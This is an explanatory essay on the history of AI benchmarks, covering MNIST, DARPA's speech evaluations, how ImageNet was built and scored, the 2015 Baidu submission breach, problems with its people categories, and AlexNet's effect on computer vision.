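# ImageNet and the Question of Whether Language Research Could Have Its Own

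## What is a benchmark, and how did shared tests enter AI research?

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, each labelled with what it shows. From 2010 to 2017, part of it was used in a yearly competition. Research teams submitted programs, and the organisers counted how often each program named the right object in photographs its developers had not used to build it. In 2012 a program called AlexNet won by a wide margin using deep learning, a family of methods that most image recognition researchers adopted within a few years. Many of them give the dataset much of the credit for this change.

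It is less clear whether language research could have had something similar. A photograph of a strawberry has a correct label, but a request for a summary or a remark in a conversation has many good replies, and it isn't obvious how to score them.

ImageNet belongs to a kind of test that AI researchers call a benchmark: a defined task with shared data, a scoring rule and a ranking of the systems that attempt it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, count four parts, because the data come in two portions (one for building the system, one for scoring it) and the ranking is a public table, the leaderboard. They illustrate this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task is to look at a small grey picture of one digit and say which it is, from 0 to 9. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, the usual version has 60,000 pictures for training and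 10,000 for testing, each 28 pixels by 28. The scoring rule is the share of test pictures that a system gets wrong. As for the leaderboard, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, one of the makers of MNIST, kept an informal one on a personal website. Some of its entries from February 1999:

| Method | Test error | Digits wrong out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (one weighted sum of the pixels per digit) | 12.0% | 1,200 |
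| Nearest neighbours (copy the label of the most similar training pictures) | 5.0% | 500 |
| Neural network with two layers | 4.7% | 470 |
| LeNet-5, a neural network with more layers | 0.95% | 95 |
| Boosted LeNet-4 (several such networks combined) | 0.7% | 70 |

The best current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy and misclassify 13 digits. At that point a benchmark no longer separates good systems from better ones, and researchers call it saturated.

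### Learning from labelled examples

The people who built these systems used supervised learning rather than writing rules for what a 7 looks like. In supervised learning, people supply examples labeled with the right answers, and a procedure fits the program to them, usually by adjusting numbers inside the program until its answers mostly match the labels.

*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) introduces the subject with one of the simplest cases, the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in 1957. The machine sorted pictures of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes by multiplying each of the 400 pixel readings by its own weight and adding up the results. A positive total meant one class, and anything else meant the other. The machine changed its weights only after a mistake. If x is the list of pixel readings, w the list of weights and y the correct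 class, written as +1 or −1, the correction is w ← w + yx, which pushes the total for that picture towards the correct side.

A modern neural network connects many of these units in layers. Each layer computes a set of weighted sums, applies a simple operation such as setting negative values to zero, and passes the results to the next layer. "Deep" learning refers to networks with many layers.

Why not score such a system on the examples it learned from? Because a program could store all 60,000 training digits with their labels, look each one up, and make no errors while knowing nothing about a digit from anybody else's pen. So researchers keep a test set apart. They compute the average error on it,

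R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the system, n the number of test examples, xᵢ a picture, yᵢ its label, and ℓ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. What they really want to know is the error the system would make on new pictures in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out when the measured figure is a fair estimate of that: the system must not depend on the test examples, the examples must be independent draws from the same source as the new pictures, and there must be enough of them.

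MNIST shows why the details of a test set matter. Its makers drew it from older government data in which Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and high school students the test digits, so a system trained on one group's handwriting was tested on another's. The makers of MNIST mixed the two groups before splitting the data. The size of the test set also matters. With 10,000 test digits and an error rate near 0.8%, the result can vary by roughly 0.09 percentage points either way depending on which digits happen to be chosen. A lead of 0.1 percentage points near the top of the 1999 table was therefore weak evidence that one system was better than another.

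Shared tests are older than MNIST. In the early 1960s, several American laboratories were building machines to read handwriting, and each tested its method on its own samples. According to Orr and Kang's *AI as a Sport* (2024), two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the 1,800 characters on punch cards, and ran other people's methods on them. One method scored 19.6%, though its inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy. The handwriting was different, so this doesn't prove the first figure dishonest, but it shows how little could be learned by comparing results from different samples. Highleyman then offered the cards to anyone who would pay for copying and postage. Bledsoe, one of the inventors of the method that had scored 19.6%, fitted it to the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten, which Orr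 and Kang think is probably the first documented split into training and test data.

### Why DARPA wanted scores

People working on machine character recognition used Highleyman's cards. Shared tests spread to the rest of AI because of a dispute over funding, or at least a shortage of it.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had funded much of the field since the 1960s. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on 45 interviews and archival research, describes yearly grants of two to three million dollars to leading researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT, with few conditions. The agency's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. By one account, they instead watched how nervous a speaker looked and how the other grant holders reacted.

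Meanwhile, researchers kept making ambitious promises. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert at MIT gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote in 1969 that speech recognition attracted money much as schemes for "turning water into gasoline" did. Speech research lost most of its funding in the 1970s. A boom in expert systems, programs that reasoned from facts and if-then rules that people had typed in, collapsed in the 1980s, and the field lost much of its remaining goodwill as a result.

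The agency's answer was the common task framework, in which competitors worked on one shared task with shared data and were scored on examples they had not seen. Historians disagree about whose idea it was. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit the DARPA manager Charles Wayne with restarting the funding in the mid-1980s, as do Orr and Kang. Koch and Peterson write that another manager, Allen Sears, proposed the scheme in 1985 and that Wayne organised the first contest. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop held that March, gives Sears at least a large part. It names Commander Sears as manager of the speech programme and reports that performance evaluation was high on the agenda.

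There is less dispute about the motive. *Datasets* quotes Church, a language researcher, who called the programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof". A sponsor could look at a curve of falling error rates without having to take anybody's word. An abstract for the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) describes common tasks as originally an attempt to guard against fraud. Church and Hestness even say that no other sort of programme could have found funding at the time, at least in America.

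### The speech contests of 1987 and 1988

The March 1987 proceedings include the rules of the first test, written by David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards (later NIST). They show how much organisers must settle before a score means anything. The two competitors were Carnegie Mellon and BBN, a research company. Texas Instruments had recorded people reading sentences on a naval theme, with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. The organisers had planned two sets of 1,200 test sentences but cut each to 100 because the machines were slow. One set had ten speakers reading ten sentences each, for systems meant to work with any voice. The other had four speakers reading 25 each, for systems that could first train on the speaker.

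A sentence counted as correct only if every word was right, with none missing and none added. The systems were also scored on the percentage of words they recognised. Pallett had to specify that "it's" and "Hong Kong" each count as one word, "Bering Strait" as two, and the date 1987 as three. The bureau also sent people to read sentences aloud at both sites. The systems processed three to five of them in half an hour, and the visitors read the rest aloud for later processing.

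The rules forbade the teams to tune their systems on the test material, but Pallett allowed so many exceptions for comparing techniques that he conceded they amounted to training on it. Both teams also had the full list of 2,200 sentences from which the organisers had drawn the test, and in some cases they had adapted their grammars to it. So although the recordings were new, this was not yet strictly a test on unseen sentences. The workshop's organiser called the March round a dress rehearsal, which seems fair.

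The two systems approached speech differently. Carnegie Mellon's was rule-based. One component divided the sound into likely phonetic units, and another matched these against a dictionary of pronunciations that the team had expanded with more than 150 rules. One rule allowed the "i" in "Columbia" to be pronounced either as a full vowel or as a "y". BBN used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that treats speech as a chain of unobserved states. Each state has some probability of producing a given stretch of sound and some probability of passing to the next. The builders estimate these probabilities from recordings, and the program then looks for the words W that maximize P(sound | W) × P(W). A member of the BBN team told Koch and Peterson that linguists had tended to look down on this as "dumb engineering".

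By their account, the statistical system came out slightly ahead in 1987, to everyone's surprise, and beat the rule-based one decisively in 1988, when five more teams were invited. They give no scores, and the story rests partly on participants' memories. A narrow win in 1987 would have meant little anyway. Each set of 100 sentences held only about 830 words, so for a system that got a tenth of them wrong, chance alone could shift the result by about a percentage point, and by more if one speaker was hard to recognize. The 1988 result is stronger evidence. It fits with BBN's final report to DARPA, in which BBN reported that its own system, BYBLOS, had the highest accuracy to date on the government's standard 1,000-word test, though this is the winner's own report. Carnegie Mellon also had a system from 1987, Sphinx, that used hidden Markov models, so the two approaches were not neatly divided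 between the two institutions.

Researchers had argued for years about whether to use rules or statistics without resolving the question, and two rounds of counting word errors did much to settle it. The measure is crude, because it treats a mistake in "the" the same as a mistake in a ship's name. But both sides had agreed to it beforehand, and their earlier arguments had no agreed measure.

Researchers gave up their independence for this. DARPA chose the problems, divided them into tasks and decided what counted as success, and industrial laboratories competed alongside universities for the money. One participant compared it to "being in first grade again". A system that made more errors got no credit for explaining something about human speech, and this is part of why AI research later narrowed to a few methods. But according to Church, researchers who had objected to two tests a year were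 soon testing themselves every hour. They could make a small change, see whether the score improved, and keep or discard the change.

The arrangement lasted and spread. NIST (1989) lists official speech tests in March and October 1987, June 1988 and February 1989. Each team could use its own scoring software in the first round, but by 1989 NIST had written uniform software. A prototype of TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, appeared on CD-ROM in December 1988. The final version held 6,300 sentences from 630 speakers, already split into training and test data. DARPA and NIST began a yearly series on text retrieval in 1992, although information retrieval, the study of how to find relevant documents, had used shared tasks since the 1960s. Evaluation took longer to become routine elsewhere in language research. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in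 the early 1990s but standard ten years later.

So language research had shared tests two decades before ImageNet. They came from the same agency that had paid for much of AI, and they had already decided one large dispute over method. If ImageNet did something for images that no test did for language, the reason must be in how it differed from the language tests.

### Image collections before ImageNet

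Image research had its own shared tests by the 2000s, but they were small. Fei-Fei Li, who later led the ImageNet project, assembled Caltech-101 with colleagues at the California Institute of Technology in 2003. It had about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, such as pianos and leopards, and some categories had only about 40 pictures. Researchers commonly trained on 15 or 30 pictures per category, far too few for a network with millions of weights to learn from scratch. The pictures were also easy because the object tended to be large and central, often on a plain background and facing the same way each time. As a result, averaging all the pictures in some categories still produces a recognisable shape. A high score might reflect this uniform composition as much as an ability to recognise objects.

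PASCAL VOC, a European competition that ran yearly from 2005 to 2012, was harder. From 2007 it used photographs from Flickr that often showed several objects, some of them partly hidden or cut off at the edge. Entrants had to identify which kinds of object were present and, in a separate task, draw a box around each one. The benchmark had a serious following, and the ImageNet competition later borrowed a good deal from its format. But the 2007 edition had just under 10,000 photographs and covered only 20 categories, including cats, bicycles, sofas and potted plants, so a program could do well without being able to recognize any other kind of object.

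## How was ImageNet built, and how did its competition work?

PASCAL VOC stayed small partly because its makers labelled the photographs themselves. Fei-Fei Li wanted pictures for most of the nouns in English, far more than any laboratory could label with its own staff. Li and Jia Deng, the project's first doctoral student, told the story in a 2017 talk, *Where have we been?* Their first plan was to hire undergraduates. They reckoned with 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures for each, three people to check every picture and a speed of two pictures per second:

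40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds,

or about 19 years for one person who never stopped. Next they considered letting programs do the sorting. But a collection sorted by a program can only be as good as the program, and they wanted one that would help people build better programs. Then a graduate student mentioned Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries ended up labelling pictures for ImageNet between 2007 and 2010. The candidates they sorted came to more than 160 million, according to Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*.

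### From dictionary entry to labelled photograph

The categories came from WordNet, a kind of dictionary that psychologists and linguists at Princeton had been building since 1985. WordNet groups English nouns into about 80,000 sets of synonyms, one for each meaning, so the bank of a river and a bank that lends money are separate entries. It also records which things are kinds of other things. A husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to mammal. Li's group used WordNet's entries and its hierarchy.

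Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) describe the next steps in *ImageNet*, the paper that introduced the collection. They sent each entry's synonyms to several image search engines. These returned at most about a thousand results per query, so the group ran more queries. For "whippet" they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", because both extra words appear in WordNet's definition, and they repeated searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The average category ended up with more than 10,000 candidate images, though the group could expect only about one search result in ten to show the right thing.

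Mechanical Turk workers filtered the candidate pictures. Each worker saw a batch with the category's definition and a Wikipedia link, and marked the pictures that contained the object, even if it was partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. Workers make mistakes and some ignore instructions, so several people voted on each picture. The number of votes needed depended on the category. Almost anyone can spot a cat, but when six workers looked for Burmese cats in three pictures, they split evenly on one and four to two on another.

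For each category, therefore, at least ten workers first voted on a sample of pictures. From these votes the group estimated how likely a picture with a given tally was to show the object:

| Votes so far | Probability for "cat" | Probability for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
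| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A program then kept collecting votes for each remaining picture until the probability passed a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, two yes votes would be enough for a cat, but three would not be enough for a Burmese cat. In some categories workers never reached a majority on any picture, which the group took as a sign that those categories are hard to show in a picture.

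To check the labels, an independent group of people reviewed pictures from 80 randomly chosen categories of mammals and vehicles. They agreed with the label 99.7% of the time, though later audits of the competition's labels found lower accuracy. The 99.7% figure means only that the named object was somewhere in the picture, because workers answered yes or no about one category at a time. They did not list what else was there, which saved a great deal of money but later made it harder for the organisers to decide how to score a system.

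When it was published in 2009, ImageNet had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories. It covered 12 branches of WordNet, including birds, furniture and geological formations. The group hoped to reach about 50 million pictures within two years but never did. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the full size as 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories, roughly 1,500 times as many pictures as Caltech-101 had.

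Few people were impressed at first. The field's main conference gave the 2009 paper a poster instead of a talk, and the team handed out ImageNet pens to attract visitors. Deng later recalled people asking why anyone would attempt thousands of objects when programs could not yet recognise one well. Li had also applied unsuccessfully for federal grants. The doubts were reasonable, since the paper's recognition experiments covered 16 kinds of mammal and showed mainly that simple matching methods worked better on clean pictures than on unsorted ones.

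### A contest on a thousand categories

In 2010 the group turned part of the collection into a benchmark, the ImageNet challenge, which they at first ran together with the organisers of PASCAL VOC. They chose 1,000 categories. From 2012 the data for the main task, naming the object in a picture, stayed the same:

| Portion | Pictures | Pictures per category | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 | public |
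| Validation | 50,000 | 50 | public |
| Test | 100,000 | 100 | withheld |

Teams used the validation pictures to compare versions of a system before submitting anything. The organisers had collected the validation and test pictures by the same procedure as ImageNet's, but had not published them as part of ImageNet.

For the first contest they drew categories at random and removed the obscure ones. No category could contain another, so a system never had to choose between "dog" and "husky". In 2011 they changed 321 categories because they were adding a task in which systems also had to draw a box around the object. "New Zealand beach" went, since it is hard to say where a beach stops. (A further task, from 2013, was to find every object of 200 kinds in a picture.)

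In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120. PASCAL VOC had a single category for all dogs, and the organisers wanted to know whether systems could make finer distinctions. Dog breeds are convenient for this because many look alike but have settled names. Every category had 100 test pictures, so dogs now decided 12% of every entrant's score, which is an odd weighting for a test of general object recognition.

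The organisers published the test labels after the 2010 contest but kept those from later contests secret. Each team ran its system on the test pictures and uploaded the answers to a server, which compared them with the hidden labels. The organisers announced the results at the end of the contest, and the most successful teams explained their methods at a workshop. Hiding the labels made it much harder for teams to tune their systems to the test material. The 1987 speech test had also banned such tuning, but had relied largely on the competitors' good faith.

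### Why systems got five guesses

A system could name up to five categories for each picture, and the answer counted as right if any of them matched the label. The top-5 error is the share of pictures on which all the guesses missed:

error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ),

where N is the number of test pictures, Cᵢ is the label of picture i, cᵢⱼ is the system's guess number j for that picture, and d is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. Because the formula takes the minimum over the guesses, one match is enough.

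The organisers chose this rule because each picture had only one label. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. A system that names the apple has correctly recognised something in the picture, and it cannot know which fruit the workers had voted on. Allowing five guesses required no extra labelling. Having workers check all 150,000 validation and test pictures for each of the 1,000 categories would have meant up to 150 million yes-or-no questions, even with only one vote on each.

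Suppose three systems look at that photograph:

| System | Its guesses, most confident first | Right on first guess? | Right by the top-5 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | apple, strawberry, lemon, fig, orange | no | yes |
| B | container ship, scuba diver, barber chair, husky, strawberry | no | yes |
| C | apple, lemon, fig, orange, pineapple | no | no |

The rule was meant for cases like A. System B gets the same credit for four absurd guesses and a correct fifth, even a lucky one, because wrong guesses carry no penalty and their order doesn't count. The score alone therefore doesn't distinguish A from B. System C gets no credit, although its first guess is correct by any ordinary standard. Random guessing rarely worked, since five random picks out of 1,000 labels include the right one for only one picture in 200.

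At first the organisers also computed two other measures. Top-1 error counts only the most confident guess. Hierarchical error depends on how far up WordNet the guess and the label first share a category, so confusing two breeds of dog counts as a smaller error than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, which is decent evidence that systems like B were not winning, at least in the early contests. If a lenient rule helps every entrant about equally, it lowers the error rates without changing who wins. From 2012 the organisers used only top-5.

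### The Baidu breach of 2015

Hidden labels do not protect a test completely, because every score reveals a little about them. A team that submits many slightly different versions of its system can keep whichever happens to do best on the test pictures. The organisers therefore limited each team to two submissions a week.

In May 2015 they noticed that a team at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, had got round the limit. According to their notice on the ImageNet website (2015), the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit allowed about 48. More than 40 came within five days in March. Baidu had claimed a record error of 4.58%, which The Register (2015) compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft.

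The extra submissions could have improved Baidu's best score by chance. With an error rate near 5% and 100,000 test pictures, chance typically shifts a score by about 0.07 percentage points. If a team submitted 200 equally good systems, the top scorer would, on average, look about 0.19 points better than it really was, or less if the systems were near-copies that failed on the same pictures. Baidu's lead over Google was about 0.2 points, so chance could explain much of it at most, and probably less. The organisers pointed out that the team could also use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further, an advantage this calculation leaves out.

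The organisers said the results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked the team to stay away from the server and the contest for 12 months. Ren Wu, who signed the team's apology, called the excess a mistake. Wu also argued, in a statement quoted in dswalter's *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, that the limit applied to each person and that the team's paper had five authors. On that reading, the team could have made about 240 submissions, so its total was within the limit. The 30 accounts and the burst in March are harder to explain. The South China Morning Post reported that Baidu's own inquiry found a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. The company dismissed a team member it did not name.

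### What the method did to categories of people

Only three of the contest's 1,000 categories were kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full collection had 2,832 such categories, containing about 8% of its pictures, and the labelling procedure failed badly on them.

WordNet covers English nouns, including insults. In 2009 Li's group removed entries whose definitions described them as offensive or as slurs, but many other insults remained. Search engines supplied photographs for these words, and enough workers approved them for inclusion. In their essay *Excavating AI*, the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen described a smiling woman in a bikini labelled "slattern, slut" and a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser". In 2019 an accompanying website, ImageNet Roulette, let people see such labels applied to their own photographs. Smithsonian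 Magazine reported that the site often labelled white people by occupation and people with darker skin by race alone.

The maintainers had started a review of their own in September 2018. In January 2019 they disabled downloads of everything except the contest's categories. Paglen complained to Wired (2019) that the data had disappeared "without anybody saying anything". The maintainers published their findings in September 2019.

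Yang and colleagues, including Li and Deng, filtered the categories in two steps. Twelve graduate students first flagged 1,593 as unsafe. Of these, 438 were offensive in any context and 1,155 could offend in some contexts, as labels for religion or sexual orientation can (The Art Newspaper, 2019). Mechanical Turk workers then rated the remaining 1,239 from 1 to 5 on how easy they were to picture, and the researchers recommended training only on those that scored at least 4.

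| Group | Categories | Pictures | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 | slurs, "orphan", "separatist" |
| Inoffensive but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 | "hobbyist", "epidemiologist" |
| Acceptable | 158 | 133,697 | "rock star", "beekeeper" |

The 1,081 inoffensive categories are a more serious problem for the method than the slurs, which a careful reader could have removed from the list. Nobody can see from a photograph that a person is a philanthropist, or in most cases that a person is Bahamian. Yet workers did agree on pictures of Bahamians, because search engines had returned people in traditional costume. The method relied on agreement between workers, who could agree on a stereotype. The category "ancient", for people who lived in ancient times, had filled up with pictures of old artefacts. When Yang and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish 143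 of the people categories, it was right 89% of the time on "ancient", because those pictures looked nothing like the others, and 55.9% of the time overall.

One odd result of the filter was that "daughter" scored a perfect 5, although a photograph of somebody's daughter looks like a photograph of any girl or woman. The researchers suspected that raters had thought of their own daughters.

In March 2021 the maintainers released a new version. They announced on their website (ImageNet, 2021) that they had filtered out 2,702 people categories, which would leave 130. But Luccioni and Crawford (2024) report in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* that the new version has 19,167 categories in total, which fits the 158 people categories in the original plan. The contest's 1,000 categories did not change. The old version also remained in use. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 image recognition models and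 found that 24 were built with the withdrawn 2011 version and only one with the new version.

They also object to the filtering itself, because they think it is wrong to sort people into fixed categories by appearance, however carefully someone edits the list. Yang and colleagues had conceded part of this. They wrote that "safe" described only the word, and did not mean that it was possible, useful or ethical to infer from a picture that the word applied to someone. But they thought some uses could be justified, such as spotting swimmers for safety monitoring, and wanted people to judge each case separately.

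### Consent and pay

The people in ImageNet's photographs had not consented to appear in the dataset. This objection applies to the contest too, because people appear in its pictures of barber chairs, beer bottles and huskies. Yang, Yau and colleagues counted 562,626 faces in 243,198 of the contest's 1,431,093 pictures (17%). In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), they blurred the faces and found that recognition systems lost very little accuracy. Blurring makes people harder to identify, but the researchers acknowledged that it gives no formal guarantee of privacy. It also doesn't meet the objection about consent, since nobody asked the people whose faces were blurred. VentureBeat reported in *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact* that the maintainers planned to withdraw the unblurred pictures, but Luccioni and Crawford still found both versions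 on the website in 2024.

The Art Newspaper called the workers low-paid and said their prejudices were bound to end up in systems trained on ImageNet. The charge of prejudice is only partly fair, because workers did not choose the word "loser" and could only accept or reject pictures that a search engine had found for it. They may have accepted some too readily, since people are more inclined to say yes when a picture fits a stereotype. The maintainers did not discuss the workers' pay in their 2019 and 2021 announcements. In the 2017 talk, Li and Deng listed the 49,000 workers among the project's contributors, in a single line below the researchers' names.

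## How much did ImageNet speed up image recognition research?

Between 2010 and 2017 the winning top-5 error in the ImageNet challenge fell from 28.2% to 2.25%, or from more than one picture in four to about one in 44. These were the winners, counting up to 2014 only entries trained on the pictures that the organisers supplied:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Share of last year's error removed | Method |
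|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | | Hand-designed features and a simple classifier |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% | The same approach with richer features |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.42% | 36% | Deep neural network with 8 layers |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.74% | 29% | Several large networks of the same kind, averaged |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.66% | 43% | 22 layers, with filters of several sizes side by side |
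| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.57% | 46% | Up to 152 layers, with shortcuts between them |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 16% | An average of existing designs |
| 2017 | Momenta and Oxford (SENet) | 2.25% | 25% | Layers that learn which of their filters to emphasise |

The 2012 drop in errors is famous because the method changed, although the drops of 2014 and 2015 removed a larger share of the remaining errors. Until then, people built recognition programs in two stages. They first designed a way to describe a picture in numbers. The 2010 winners used one called SIFT, which records the directions in which brightness changes within many small patches. A classifier then learned a weighted sum of these numbers for each category, and only this stage learned from the labels. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum,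 Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023) that practitioners thought one great hand-made feature mattered far more than the choice of learning algorithm.

### How AlexNet worked

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto gave their network, AlexNet, the pixels and let it learn the description as well. It had eight layers of weights, and the first five were convolutional. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the picture, and at each position the program computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it. A filter that detects a diagonal edge in one corner will detect the same edge anywhere else, so the network doesn't have to learn it separately for every position.

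This saves an enormous number of weights. AlexNet's first filters covered 11 by 11 pixels and moved four pixels at a time over a picture of 227 by 227, which gives

(227 − 11) / 4 + 1 = 55

stops in each direction. The layer had 96 filters, each reading three colours, and so needed 11 × 11 × 3 × 96 = 34,848 weights. If each of its 55 × 55 × 96 outputs had had a separate weight for every input value, it would have needed about 45 billion.

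The last three layers connected every unit to every unit of the layer before, and they held nearly all of the network's 60 million weights. The network had about 47 weights for each training picture, enough to memorise much of the training set instead of learning general patterns. The team countered this in two main ways. They trained the network on random crops and mirror images, which turned each picture into 2,048 slightly different ones. They also used dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in some layers at every training step so that no unit could depend on another particular unit being active.

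Training a network of this size on ordinary processors would have taken far too long. Krizhevsky used graphics processors, chips made for video games that do many simple multiplications at once, because training consists mostly of such multiplications. The network didn't fit into the memory of one card, so Krizhevsky split it across two, which cost about $500 each and ran in a bedroom at Krizhevsky's parents' house. Training went through the 1.2 million training pictures 90 times and took five to six days.

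AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4% when trained only on the supplied pictures. The often-quoted 15.3% comes from an entry that averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which the team had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of about 15 million pictures. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2%, so AlexNet led by just under ten points by the first figure and nearly eleven by the second. The lead was too large to be explained by which pictures happened to be in the test. Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test pictures and found that AlexNet's error stayed between 16.0% and 16.8% in 99.9% of cases, and the runner-up's between 25.7% and 26.7%.

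### A contest changes sides

Before AlexNet the challenge was not thriving. Eleven teams took part in 2010, four in 2011 and six in 2012. The best score had hardly moved, and the runner-up of 2012 did slightly worse than the winner of 2011. This comparison is a little unfair, because the organisers had changed many of the categories in between and added dog breeds. Xerox, the winner of 2011, entered again in 2012 with partners and a similar method, and had an error rate of 27.1%.

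Individual laboratories were still improving. The Tokyo group went from 44.6% in 2010 to 36.0% and then to 26.2%. But the better groups seemed to be converging, since three of the five conventional entries in 2012 fell between 26% and 27.1%. This looks like a ceiling, though two years is a short time from which to infer one.

In 2013, 24 teams entered, more than in the previous three years combined, and the great majority used deep convolutional networks. Of the 18 that attempted the main task, 16 had error rates below 26% and nine beat AlexNet. In 2014, 36 teams entered, and almost all used deep convolutional networks. No standard software existed for training networks on graphics processors when Krizhevsky published his code, so the release must have made switching much easier.

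The change reached well beyond the contest. Stan Birchfield writes in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) that by 2018, when he published a computer vision textbook he had worked on for 12 years, deep learning had "eclipsed nearly all of the old methods." But it hasn't entirely replaced them, since 29 of the new book's 44 chapters still teach classical techniques, many of them for problems such as calibrating a camera or reconstructing a scene in three dimensions.

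With nearly everyone using the same kind of network, much of the competition was about depth. Deeper networks can build more complicated features out of simple ones, but they are hard to train. To correct the weights of an early layer, the training procedure sends a signal backwards from the output, and every layer on the way multiplies it by something. If each layer halved the signal, about a millionth of it would remain after 20 layers. The Microsoft team of 2015 dealt with this by adding each block's input to its output:

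y = x + F(x),

where x is what enters the block and F is what its layers compute. The rate at which y changes with x is then 1 + F′(x), so the signal gets through even when F′(x) is close to zero.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The first argument against crediting ImageNet is that the general idea behind AlexNet was already more than 20 years old. Yann LeCun's group had built a convolutional network called LeNet in 1989 and trained it in essentially the same way. Koch and Peterson call the two designs nearly identical and attribute the difference to size, which grew from about 10,000 weights to 60 million. This understates the importance of dropout and a few other changes that made training work better.

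Hardware was also improving independently of ImageNet. In 2006 researchers used a graphics processor to run a convolutional network four times as fast as an ordinary processor could. By 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, had achieved a 60-fold speedup. Their networks won four image competitions between May 2011 and September 2012, including ones for recognizing traffic signs and Chinese handwriting. The AlexNet paper describes one of these networks as "somewhat similar" to AlexNet.

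Deep networks also improved speech recognition. In 2011 a Microsoft team reported that one had cut the word error rate on a standard test of telephone speech from 27.4% to 18.5%. That was a reduction of about a third, nearly as large as AlexNet's a year later. Speech researchers had been running shared tests since the 1980s.

So deep learning was already advancing, but it is much less clear that image researchers would have noticed without ImageNet. Cireșan's victories did not persuade them, perhaps because reading traffic signs seemed a narrower problem than naming whatever is in a photograph. In 2011 Hinton asked Jitendra Malik, a leading vision researcher who doubted neural networks, what would convince him. Malik suggested PASCAL VOC. Hinton said it was too small, so Malik suggested ImageNet.

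The exchange suggests that ImageNet was suitable both for training a large neural network and for testing it in a way sceptics accepted, while other datasets of the time were suitable for only one of these purposes. Sceptics respected PASCAL VOC as a test, but in 2010 it had only about 20,000 pictures, or one for every 3,000 or so weights in AlexNet. ImageNet had enough pictures to train the network. Its organisers had not designed it to favour neural networks, and the sceptics had accepted it as a fair test before they knew who would win. When AlexNet won, LeCun called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision", and the entry lists of the next two years support his claim.

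ImageNet probably brought the switch to deep networks forward by a few years, though nobody can rerun the decade without it to check. Other large collections appeared in 2014, among them COCO, with 328,000 pictures and 2.5 million outlined objects. Their makers had ImageNet's example to follow, so without it these collections might have come later or been smaller. Still, graphics processors were cheap and deep networks were already beating older methods in other fields, so it is hard to believe that image researchers would have waited another ten years to adopt them.

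### Data, computing power or better methods?

The challenge's training set stayed fixed, so the fall in error from 16.4% to 2.25% after the field switched to neural networks had little to do with extra labelled pictures. It must have come mostly from larger networks, more computing and better designs.

Those are hard to separate. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) cites an earlier study by Thompson and others in which the amount of computation explained 71% of the variance in performance on ImageNet. Later networks tended to be both bigger and better designed, so the amount of computation also tracks simultaneous improvements in design, and the 71% shouldn't be read as the share of the improvement due to computation.

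Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu tried to separate the causes of progress in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). They fitted a model in which error depends on computation, data and publication date, and concluded that better algorithms had contributed about as much as more computing. They estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given score every nine months, with a plausible range of four to 25 months. Because that range is so wide, the even split is only a rough estimate.

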